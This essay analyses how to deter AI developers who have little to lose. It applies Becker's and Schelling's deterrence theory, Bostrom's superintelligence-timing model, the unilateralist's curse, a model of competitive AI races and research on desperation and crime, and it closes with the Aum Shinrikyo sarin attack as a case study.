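# Deterring AI Developers Who Have Nothing to Lose

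## Deterrence and the stake in the status quo

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an act by giving them reason to expect that it would leave them worse off. Courts use it against theft, and states use it against invasion. If most leading AI developers agreed to slow down, what would deter one who had nothing to lose by continuing? That developer might be a person, a company, a non-state group or a state. The conduct to deter is reckless AI development, which means building or releasing an AI system despite a substantial risk of catastrophe that falls mostly on others.

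### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress, and within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed the idea, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee to review the audits. The accord is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026)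 notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the broader industry. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

On 30 November Amodei and the heads of OpenAI renewed their calls, and Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay with no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei now wants a statute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. A statute would settle what such a company may do, but whether the company obeys depends on what it expects to happen if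 it doesn't and on how much it has to lose.

### Punishment, denial and assurance

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker 1974). It assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on other activities. Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the person, and expected utility is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose an offence brings an income Y, the probability of conviction is p, and the punishment is as bad for the offender as losing a sum of money f. The expected utility is then p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y). Raising p or f lowers it, so fewer people offend.

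Becker also considered the legal alternatives to crime, which matter more here than the police and penalties that most discussions of deterrence focus on. When someone can earn more legally, they have less incentive to offend, even if policing and sentences stay the same. Prisoners lose earnings as well as freedom, so the same sentence is generally a greater loss to someone who could have earned more outside. Becker thought that offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, not in their basic motives.

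In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling observed that anyone who wants to exploit a capacity to hurt has to know what the adversary treasures and what scares him. The adversary has to understand which behaviour will bring the harm and which will avert it. A threat therefore works only if it comes with what Schelling called "the corresponding assurance", often implicit, that the harm will not come if the adversary complies.

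Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening a penalty for it, such as prison for the director of a company that trains a forbidden model. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. For example, a government that controls the supply of advanced chips may persuade a group without any that trying to train a forbidden model is not worthwhile. If the group tries anyway, the lack of chips can still stop it, whereas punishing someone after the act does not undo it.

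Assurance is a credible promise that an actor who complies will not be punished or exploited anyway. Among AI companies the worry is mostly exploitation, since a company that slows down may lose customers to one that does not. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, and it later spoke of a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), an account of the company's November post, adds that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI, which has a great deal to lose, is asking for assurance when it says that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

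### When an actor holds back

A single inequality can hold all of this. An actor who is considering a reckless project holds back if

S ≥ dP + (1 − d)[qW + (1 − q)L]

where the symbols have these meanings:

- S is the value to the actor of the status quo, meaning the life, business or position it has or expects to have if it holds back.
- d is the chance that someone stops the project and punishes the actor for it.
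- P is the value to the actor of its situation after the punishment.
- q is the chance that the project succeeds if nobody stops it.
- W is the value of success to the actor, and L is the value of failure.

The left side is what the actor gets for certain by holding back, and the right side is the gamble of going ahead. Someone intervenes with probability d, leaving the actor with P. Otherwise the project continues and yields either W or L. This is Becker's comparison, except that the offender's proceeds are also uncertain. The actor's stake in the status quo is what it would lose if the gamble failed or it was punished, so the stake depends on how far S exceeds L and P.

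The rule does not include the harm to everyone else. Becker also used separate functions for the harm to society and the gain to offenders, and took the difference as the net damage. A developer's failure might kill millions of people and still be only a moderately bad L for the developer. If a developer fully expects to die in the catastrophe, L is very low and the danger itself helps deter the developer.

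Suppose an actor has a 0.3 chance of success, success is worth 100, and failure and punishment are both worth 0. If nobody interferes, the gamble is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so an actor whose status quo is worth 30 or more needs no threat. Otherwise, a threat deters the actor if S ≥ (1 − d) × 30, where S is the value of the status quo and d is the chance of punishment. At S = 20, d must be at least about 0.33, and at S = 5, about 0.83. At S = 0, punishment must be certain, because the actor has nothing to lose and any chance of avoiding punishment makes the gamble better than the status quo.

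If the punisher imposes a harsher penalty, so that P falls from 0 to −60 and all else stays the same, the rule at S = 5 becomes 5 ≥ −60d + 30(1 − d), and a 0.28 chance of punishment is enough to deter the actor. The table shows the minimum chance of punishment needed in each case.

| Value of the status quo (S) | If punishment leaves the actor at 0 | If punishment leaves the actor at −60 |
|---|---|---|
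| 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| −50 | no chance suffices | 0.89 |
| −60 | no chance suffices | 1 |

The pattern is easier to see after some rearranging. Write G for the value of the gamble when nobody interferes, so that G = qW + (1 − q)L. As long as G is greater than both S and P, the actor holds back if

d ≥ (G − S) / (G − P)

The numerator is the temptation, or how much better the unhindered gamble is for the actor than the status quo. The denominator is how much worse off the actor is if punished than if allowed to gamble. When S falls to P, the fraction equals 1 and only certain punishment deters.

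How much an actor has to lose therefore depends on the distance between S and the punishment floor, the worst outcome that a punisher can in practice impose on that actor, and not on whether S is low. In one column of the table, no uncertain threat can deter the actor at S = 0, while in the other a one-in-three chance of punishment is enough. The actor's circumstances are the same in both columns, but the punisher's powers differ. The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, since adding 60 to every value leaves each required chance unchanged. Someone with no money may still have their liberty to lose, and a state with a ruined economy may still have a government that wants to survive.

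A developer can have nothing to lose either because its situation is already as bad as the punishment or because the punishment is too mild to leave it worse off. Suppose an inspector who discovers a dangerous project only shuts it down and sends everybody home. If the attempt used up no money or time, the developer's payoff from being caught (P) would equal its payoff from the status quo (S), and deterrence would require a discovery chance of 1, however rich the developer was. In practice an attempt does use up money and time, which puts P somewhat below S, but a small gap still requires a very high chance of discovery.

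### What a policy can change

A policy can raise S, raise d, lower P, or reduce the chance or value of success. Some of these changes are better substitutes for each other than others, and how well they substitute depends on the actor's situation.

Becker's analysis shows that deterrence can be cheap when the punishment floor is very low. Raising the probability of conviction costs money for police and courts. If offenders are neutral towards risk, the authorities can lower that probability, raise the punishment by the same percentage, and keep the number of offences the same for less money. At the limit, the argument favours very rare convictions with very heavy penalties, and Becker saw a tendency of this kind in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In the example, a punisher who could push P down to −470 would deter the actor at S = 5 with a chance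 of only 0.05. This saving disappears near the punishment floor, where P cannot go any lower and the punisher has to rely on d. Occasional inspections backed by heavy penalties therefore fail to deter developers near the floor, such as companies that own too little to pay their fines.

Denial lowers q, the chance of success. With P at 0 and S at 5, halving q from 0.3 to 0.15 lowers the required chance of punishment from 0.83 to 0.67, and cutting q to 0.05 removes the need for a threat. For the actor at S = 0, the same measures leave the required chance of punishment at 1, because any chance of 100 is better than a certain 0. Denial still makes this actor's attempts fail more often, but it does not deter them unless success is impossible or trying takes a lot of money or effort.

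Raising S from 0 to 5 lowers the required chance of punishment from certainty to 0.83, and raising it to 20 lowers that chance to 0.33, with no change in the penalty. Policy can also lower S. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, objected to Amodei's plan on the grounds that mandatory audits and evaluations are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb and startups cannot. His objection is about competition, but these costs could also weaken deterrence. If compliance took 15 from a company whose status quo is worth 20, the chance of punishment needed to deter it would rise from 0.33 to 0.83. Amodei's answer is to apply the law only to frontier companies, which spares small companies the cost but also exempts them from inspections.

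Amodei (2026) also counts on an incentive that needs no law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join, after which those companies take much more interest in the practice. This makes restraint more valuable to any company that competes for the same people, but it has no effect on a developer who has stopped competing for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) raises a different objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a safety-minded company racing at the front leads others to race towards superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks) too.

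An agreement to slow down probably makes developers who stay out of it harder to deter, because a holdout has a better chance of getting there first if the leaders hold back. If this raises q from 0.3 to 0.5, with P at 0, the chance of punishment needed to deter the actor at S = 20 rises from 0.33 to 0.6. The more developers join a pact, the more its members have to offer or threaten those who have not joined.

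Deterrence also depends on assurance, the actor's confidence that it will not be punished if it complies. Suppose the actor sees a 0.1 chance of being punished even if it complies. With S at 20 and P at −60, holding back is then worth only 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−60) = 12, and the chance of punishment needed to deter the actor from going ahead rises from 0.11 to 0.20. If the actor expects the same treatment whatever it does, the threat has no effect, however severe it is. This illustrates Schelling's point about contingency. Assurance matters most for actors who have reason to distrust the people making the promise, as isolated states and wanted criminals often do.

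The rule assumes that the authorities stop the project before it succeeds or fails. Many legal penalties come only after something has gone wrong, so a developer who succeeds avoids them and keeps W. At S = 5, with the same punishment of −60, deterrence would then require about a 0.6 chance of punishment after a failure, compared with 0.28 if the authorities step in beforehand. A catastrophe may also leave no court to impose the penalty.

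### The actor's own numbers

The rule assumes that the actor calculates and believes the numbers. Becker thought this assumption less demanding than it sounds, and denied that his approach needed "perfect knowledge" or "lightning-fast calculation". People only need to respond in roughly the right direction when incentives change. But every quantity in the inequality is the actor's own estimate. A developer that wrongly thinks its system is safe will set q too high, and may go ahead even though it has a great deal to lose.

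A punisher most needs to influence the developer's estimate of d, which depends on whether anyone will notice the project and whether anyone will then act. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, held that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's own intentions, since some nations have bluffed and others have made sincere threats but changed their minds when the time came to act. Suppose a developer sees a 0.9 chance that inspectors will find its project, but only a 0.3 chance that the government will then carry out its threat. The product is 0.27, just short of the 0.28 needed to deter the actor at S = 5 even with the harsher punishment. Perfect detection would raise the product only to 0.30, while convincing the developer that the government had a 0.5 chance of acting would raise it to 0.45.

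## The argument that a few developers with little to lose set the risk

Most people who build advanced AI would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone else, and many of them have families, money and careers to lose as well. It seems to follow that they need no threat to make them careful, and that the danger comes from a small number of developers who have less to lose. In steps, the argument runs:

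1. A catastrophe would take from developers whatever they now have.
2. Developers who value what they have, and believe in the danger, therefore hold back without any threat.
3. Some developers have little to forfeit.
4. A small number of developers is enough to cause the catastrophe.

The risk then depends on how much those few developers have to lose. If this is right, a government can focus on finding them and changing their situation. But this policy would miss much of the danger if contented developers gamble too.

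### Whether people with a lot to lose hold back

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe see the race to build superintelligence as a mistake rather than a conflict. They argue that nobody who runs a leading laboratory wants to kill everyone. A chief executive whose system did so would die too, and one whose system brought everyone abundance and long life would hardly need wealth or position. They conclude that the people who are rushing are acting against their own interests, and that the remedy is to explain this to them.

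This overlooks several things a developer might want. A world with superintelligence may still have rich and poor, and whoever controls the successful system could end up far richer than everyone else. Someone who does not expect to live long enough to benefit may care more about earning well in the meantime. People are also good at avoiding a close look at evidence that would oblige them to give up their work, so explaining it to them has little effect.

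A developer who fully accepts the warning may still go ahead. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes a person who must either deploy the largest model to date or try to call off the project. The person sees a 1% chance that this model is the one that endangers humanity, and values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as their own career. If calling off the project would end that career, the person expects to lose less than a tenth of a career by deploying and a whole career by stopping. Stopping would look better only if they valued humanity's future at more than 100 careers.

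The reasoning works because most of the harm falls on other people. It also works for small decisions. A client may believe that AI lawyers are gradually disempowering humanity, but still pay $100 for one instead of $10,000 for a human lawyer because they think one more customer makes little difference.

Rivals strengthen the temptation. If the person in the example thinks there is a 0.8 chance that somebody else will deploy an equally dangerous model anyway, stopping removes only a fifth of the 1% risk, and humanity's future would have to be worth 500 careers to them for stopping to be worthwhile. AI Impacts also expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that led to it. A developer could enjoy the salary and reputation for most of a lifetime, so they would lose much less to the catastrophe than is assumed in the argument.

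The same person might well stop if they saw an immediate 50% chance of extinction, since by the same reckoning the expected loss from deploying would equal up to five careers. But small risks accumulate. A hundred independent decisions of this kind, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, would together carry a chance of about 63%, even though nobody involved was desperate and everybody believed in the danger.

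### The comparison with risky surgery

The argument so far has treated a developer's own survival as a reason for caution. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) questions whether it should be. About 170,000 people already die every day, and a superintelligence that did what its makers intended might cure disease and reverse ageing. Bostrom therefore compares AI development to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, which a healthy player could decline to play. The surgery may kill the patient at once, but without it the patient faces a small daily risk of death that accumulates until it is fatal.

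His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone's risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average remaining life when

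(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and this holds for any x below about 97%.

The figure rests on some strong assumptions. Bostrom takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations has no weight. He also assumes that every year of life counts equally, that waiting is not an option, and that nothing worse than death can happen, although a superintelligence controlled by a few people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

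The highest tolerable risk depends heavily on the assumptions. If success raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, it would be 33%. If people could expect 1,400 years but discounted future years at 3% a year, it would be about 44%. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and he accounts for this in his later models.

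Waiting matters more than any of these changes. If safety research reduces the risk over time, a person should wait as long as another year of research removes more danger than another year of ordinary life adds. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death today, m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Bostrom's basic timing model, life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

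(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

or at once if it is already lower. The table applies this to people with different life expectancies, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Risk at which it pays to stop waiting | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
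| 80 | 94% | 10% | 15 years |

Everyone in the table sees the choice between launching now and never launching in much the same way, but their best waiting times differ greatly. Someone with 10 years left would launch almost immediately, at a risk nearly five times as high as someone with 80 years left would accept. Bostrom likewise concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should, from a purely self-interested point of view, prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

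The argument also implies that better medicine would make people more patient. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with no more risk of dying than they now face in under 10 years. The effect is weaker for people who discount the future at 3% a year, because they are impatient for the benefits even if they are unlikely to die first.

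This weakens the premise that people who value their lives need no threat to deter them. On Bostrom's account, the value of the status quo (S in the decision rule) is at most a few more decades of life, and success may be worth many times as much. If so, everyone is in something like the position of a developer with little to lose, and people differ only in degree.

The same formula applies to governments and companies. If success removed all other threats, m₁ would be zero. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and a government fears a 1% yearly chance of nuclear attack or overthrow. With the same 10% yearly progress in safety, humanity would do best to wait until the risk of launching had fallen to about 1%, but the government would launch at about 9%. Publishing a new safety technique could then do harm. If it cut the risk from 12% to 5%, the government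 would launch a system it would otherwise have held back, at five times the risk at which humanity would do best to launch.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of recklessness for leaving out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubts that the calculation describes what people want for themselves. He expects the average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would not name even 1%. He thinks a launch should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

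Whether humanity has consented is a moral question, and a developer who does not care about consent has no more to lose without it. But what people want helps predict their behaviour. A developer who wants their children to grow up, or humanity to continue, would lose much more in a catastrophe than their own remaining 40 years of life. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but expects it to roughly cancel out, because the young also have parents and grandparents who would benefit from an early launch.

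Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that would die. On this reading, the simplest calculation gives a 97% chance of extinction the same score as a plan that kills 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. Yet the 97% chance of extinction seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because the plan's survivors could have descendants. A defender of the calculation could reply that killing people on purpose differs morally from running a risk that everybody shares, even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

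Bostrom calculates that, on the stated assumptions, a launch would raise life expectancy at any level of risk below 97%. He does not present 97% as an acceptable risk, and he concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In his more detailed models, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once a system is ready, because he expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the system itself.

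That answer rebuts the charge that he recommends a 97% gamble, but not the point about self-interest. A developer with a strong enough wish to live longer and little concern for people not yet born would prefer an early launch without needing a philosophical theory. The calculation does not address how many developers are like that, which is an empirical question. The people in charge of deployment may seldom be very old or very ill, and Bostrom himself notes that people who are neither would have a prudential reason to favour waiting.

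### When one mistaken developer is enough

A small group can cause a catastrophe even if nobody in it is desperate or selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several agents who want only the common good and can each take a step that would greatly affect the others. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, because only one agent needs to overestimate its value.

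Suppose five developers could each release the same AI system. Releasing it would be bad for the world, with a value of −1, but nobody knows this value. Each developer estimates it independently, with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. Each has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good. The chance that at least one of the five reaches this conclusion and releases the system is 58%. With ten developers, it is 82%. If the five instead averaged their estimates and followed the result, the chance of a release would be only about 1%.

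*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse, a similar effect at auctions. The winning bidder has outbid everybody else and so may well have paid too much.

The size of the curse depends on how independent the developers' errors are. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test, they would tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a release would stay near 16% however many developers there were. The curse also applies only if the step is in fact harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that the historical record does not support their principle of conformity, which would restrain people from acting alone.

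Such restraint can also block a beneficial release. If the release in the example were worth +1 and required all five developers to agree, they would block it 58% of the time. In a history full of useful inventions, people who acted alone would look wise. But that is weak evidence about extinction, because no historian could record a case of a lone inventor causing it.

The curse matters for deterrence because it does not depend on how much a developer has to lose. The developer who goes ahead may be rich, happy and devoted to humanity, and differs from the others only in having erred most in the project's favour. Offering such a developer a better life would not correct its estimate, but showing it the other four estimates might.

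### When the most reckless developer sets the pace

Developers may also take too much risk even when they judge it correctly. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a contest among players who all understand the odds. Each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps to win the contest, but beyond some unknown level the technology destroys everyone. The loosest restrictions any player chooses therefore determine the risk for all.

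A catastrophe is worth −1 to every player, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth π, which may differ from player to player. If xᵢ is the looseness that player i chooses, its chance of winning, provided that everybody survives, is

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + … + x_N^α)

where α measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. When α is 1, a player who is twice as loose as a rival is twice as likely to win. When α is very large, the loosest player almost always wins.

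The loosest player determines the risk, so any player who is more cautious gains nothing by it. That player can relax a little and improve its chance of winning without adding danger, so all players end up at the same level of caution. Whether they can stay there depends only on the player most tempted to loosen further, the one with the highest π, whom Polborn calls the most reckless. It is always stable for every player to be as loose as possible, because no player can then reduce the risk alone, but there may also be safer stable outcomes.

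In Polborn's numerical example, risk rises in proportion to looseness. The probability of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is then

1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (απ)]

where π belongs to the most reckless player. The table gives the result for α = 1.

| Number of players | Most reckless player has π = 0.1 | π = 1 | π = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 14% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 14% | 28% |
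| 5 | 1.5% | 12% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 8% | 20% |

If four out of five players have π = 0.1 and the fifth has π = 1, the risk is 12%, the same as if all five had π = 1. Replacing the fifth with another cautious player would lower it to 1.5%. This is close to the claim that a few developers set the risk, except that here a single player sets it.

In the column for π = 0.1, the risk is highest with two players and falls as more join, whereas adding polluters usually makes pollution worse. Polborn argues that a player in a larger contest gains less from a small increase in power, because it still has many rivals to beat, while a catastrophe is just as fatal to it.

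Polborn proves this for π up to 1 and regards the limit as mild. A player with π = 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and tossing a fair coin for victory or catastrophe, and almost everybody would refuse that toss. A developer with little to lose might accept it. Suppose winning is worth 100 and catastrophe 0. If losing the contest but surviving is worth 91 to a developer, its π is about 0.1, because it would gain 9 by winning and lose 91 in a catastrophe. If surviving a loss is worth 50, π is 1, and if it is worth 20, π is 4. At π = 4, a third player raises the risk slightly, from 25% to 28%, so the reassuring result is least reliable for desperate developers.

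A developer with a great deal to lose can also have a high π if it values winning much more. For example, a developer whose life after losing is worth 91, but who values winning at 455, also has a π of 4.

Competition can produce high risk even without such a player. With two players and π at 0.1, the risk rises from 2.3% to 6.7% if α is 3 instead of 1, and to 42% if α is 30. If choosing alone, either player would give up the prize rather than accept even a one-in-five chance of catastrophe for certain victory. They take the larger risk when competing because a small lead decides the contest, so a player who held back would lose the prize to the other.

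The formula needs care when many players compete in a contest that strongly favours the most powerful, because it checks only whether a player would benefit from loosening its restrictions slightly. A player may benefit from a large change even when a small one would not help. With ten players, π = 0.1 and α = 3, the formula gives a risk of 2.6%. If one player then doubled its looseness, its chance of winning (if everyone survived) would rise from 10% to 47%, while the risk of catastrophe would rise only to 5.2%. The player would gain from this change, so the outcome is not stable. Large changes stop being beneficial when the common risk is about 3.4%, still well below the 6.7% for two players.

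Adding developers raises the risk in the unilateralist's curse but usually lowers it in Polborn's model, because the two make different assumptions about newcomers. In the curse, each newcomer brings another independent chance of a bad error. Polborn fixes the most reckless player's π and adds players who are no more eager to win. A real newcomer, however, may be more reckless than anyone already there. Suppose each player has a 5% chance of having π = 1 and otherwise has π = 0.1. If α is 1, the average risk is 3.5% with two players, 3.9% with five and 3.6% with ten, so the two effects nearly cancel.

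Polborn also assumes that every player can build equally powerful technology, that restrictions cost nothing, and that no outside authority can intervene. A desperate group without chips or skilled engineers would not determine how fast others develop AI, although more such groups may enter the contest as dangerous systems become cheaper.

### What survives of the argument

The argument assumes that a catastrophe would take away everything a developer has. This is sound if extinction comes soon, although even then the developer loses only the remaining years of their life. It is much weaker if extinction comes decades later. The argument also assumes that well-placed people who believe in the danger will hold back without being threatened. This is false as a general rule, but it is plausible when the risk is large and near, and when holding back would prevent the harm rather than leave a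 rival to cause it.

It remains plausible that some developers have little to lose, but how dangerous this makes them also depends on what they could gain. A single developer can set the risk if it has the means and nobody stops it. It may be a desperate actor, which sees the risk but values its present prospects so little that taking the risk seems worthwhile. It may also be a reckless actor, which has much to lose but underestimates the risk or ignores the part that falls on others.

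The risk therefore depends on whichever capable developer finds the gamble most attractive, and having little to lose is only one of several reasons it might. Giving that developer more to lose helps if that is the reason, but does little if the developer believes its system is safe.

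## Different ways of having nothing to lose

The phrase "nothing to lose" covers at least four conditions, and each affects a different part of the decision rule.

- The status quo is bad. The actor's life or business is worth so little to it that S is barely higher than the value of failure (L).
- The punishment floor is high. Either the punisher can take little from the actor, so P is close to S, or the punisher cannot reach the actor at all, so d is close to zero. Both can be true of someone who lives very well.
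- The actor's personal horizon is short. Someone who expects to live for one more year has little to fear from a penalty or a catastrophe that would come in ten.
- The actor does not mind a catastrophe, or wants one. L is then no lower than S, and it may be as high as the value of success (W).

None of these describes the reckless actor, who has much to lose but overestimates q or ignores the harm to others. People disagree widely about the danger. According to *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI that matches human abilities to bring a golden age rather than kill everyone. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Two developers with equally good lives could therefore make opposite decisions about the same project.

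### The desperation threshold

De Courson and Nettle's *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (2021) models how a bad status quo can lead people to gamble. People in the model repeatedly choose between working alone, cooperating in a group, and joining a cooperating group to try to steal what it produces. Working alone returns exactly the resources a person puts in, while cooperating returns 1.2 times what they put in as long as nobody in the group cheats. In the standard version, a thief has a one-in-three chance of being caught and losing 10 units of resources, and otherwise gains 5, so theft breaks even on average.

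The model's distinctive feature is a desperation threshold. People benefit steadily from having more resources, but anyone who ends a round below the threshold also suffers a severe, fixed loss. De Courson and Nettle set the threshold at zero.

Someone with 20 units does best to cooperate if the others are trustworthy. Someone at −3 stays there by working alone, and if a round of cooperation brings in less than 3 units, cooperating also leaves them below zero. Stealing gives them a two-in-three chance of reaching 2. If they are caught, they fall to −13, but they would have ended the round below the threshold anyway.

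Doubling the punishment to 20 units makes theft a losing bet, with an average loss of about 3.3 units, but De Courson and Nettle find that theft is still the best choice for people who are desperate enough. Raising the chance of punishment has slightly more effect. If it reaches nine in ten, people close to the threshold do better to gamble on cooperating, but stealing is still the best choice for those far below it.

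In the decision rule, a desperate actor's S is close to P, and a harsher penalty barely lowers P. Suppose the status quo is worth 2 and a successful gamble 30. If doubling the fine lowers P only from 0 to −1, the chance of punishment needed to deter the actor falls only from 0.93 to 0.90.

De Courson and Nettle note that the evidence does not clearly show that harsher punishment reduces offending, but that there is more evidence that making punishment more likely does, though perhaps only modestly. Becker had pointed out that severity would matter less if offenders liked risk. The threshold could help explain the pattern even if offenders are normally cautious, because it gives a reason why they might take a risk that is bad on average.

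In the model, both desperate and comfortable people should steal when punishment is so weak or unlikely that theft is profitable on average. Only people in the middle should refrain, because a punishment would push them below the threshold. An AI company so rich that a fine barely affects it may be like the comfortable thief.

Prospects matter as well as present resources. If people's fortunes tend to return quickly to the average, they have to be much worse off before theft is worthwhile, because they can expect to recover without it. A struggling developer who expects new customers next year has a similar reason to wait.

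De Courson and Nettle also simulated populations of 500 people with the same average resources but different degrees of inequality. Cooperation became almost universal when the standard deviation of resources was 3, but when it was 4, early theft by only about 10% of the population was enough to destroy trust, and everyone else switched to working alone. Greater equality or social mobility generally restored cooperation, but harsher punishment did not. An agreement between AI developers also depends on trust, so a few desperate members could lead the rest to abandon it. But the model's numbers do not apply to AI developers, because it describes repeated thefts by individuals, whereas a large AI project takes many people and a lot of money.

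### Evidence that desperate people gamble

Participants in laboratory games tend to take more risks when they are below an artificial threshold, such as a minimum score needed to win any money. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) found that desperate participants in small experimental societies were more likely to steal.

The effect of such thresholds on ordinary life is harder to show. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) used monthly surveys of 472 adults in the UK and France over a year. Participants chose between a 50% chance of €800 and a certain sum, which rose in steps from €100 to €700. Those who accepted more than four of the seven gambles counted as risk takers, because they had turned down a certain sum of at least €500 for a gamble worth €400 on average. Those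 who accepted none counted as risk avoiders.

| Survey responses | Risk takers | Risk avoiders |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 6% | 17.4% |
| Lowest 5% by income relative to unavoidable costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| Lowest 5% by how secure people felt | 12% | 23.7% |

People with few resources were more often at either extreme of risk taking, although the rise in risk takers from 6% to 8.4% was not statistically significant. The model predicts a V shape, in which people take fewer risks as they get poorer, then more once they fall below the threshold. De Courson and colleagues found good support for this only when they measured resources by how secure people felt about their home, job and livelihood, and only with one of their two statistical methods.

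The gambles were hypothetical, and the survey could not show that poverty caused the risk taking. An anxious person, for example, might report both more financial worry and more willingness to gamble. Participants also tended to take fewer risks in months when their income fell relative to their costs, which does not fit the simple idea that hardship makes people reckless.

Even among the people who felt least secure, risk avoiders outnumbered risk takers by about two to one. A government that treated money trouble as a sign of dangerous intentions would therefore mostly identify cautious people. It might learn more from how secure developers feel than from their finances.

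### A sect with a great deal to lose

On 20 March 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. According to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500. The sect had members, money and property, which it used to develop weapons, so it was not desperate in de Courson and Nettle's sense.

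In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied how the sect did this. The project took several years, according to the introductory page from its publisher, the think tank CNAS (2011). It drew on extensive interviews with key members, including some on death row, according to an analysis by NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. Japan could therefore threaten the sect's leaders with death, and they had a great deal else to lose. Under the decision rule, both facts should have made them easy to deter.

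Their beliefs probably explain why they were not. Aum was an apocalyptic sect, and people who expect the world to end soon have less reason to protect their place in it, so their L is much higher than an outsider would assume, and their S may be lower. Aum's biological weapons programme failed, but Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the sect, and its chemical weapons worked. An ordinary investor who kept failing would lower their estimate of q and give up.

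Another possible explanation for the Tokyo attack is that police were preparing to raid the sect, so its leaders may have felt that they were about to lose everything and had little reason to hold back. But the sect had been developing weapons for years and had already used them in attacks when its position was more secure. The imminent raid may therefore explain the timing of the attack better than it explains why the sect had sarin.

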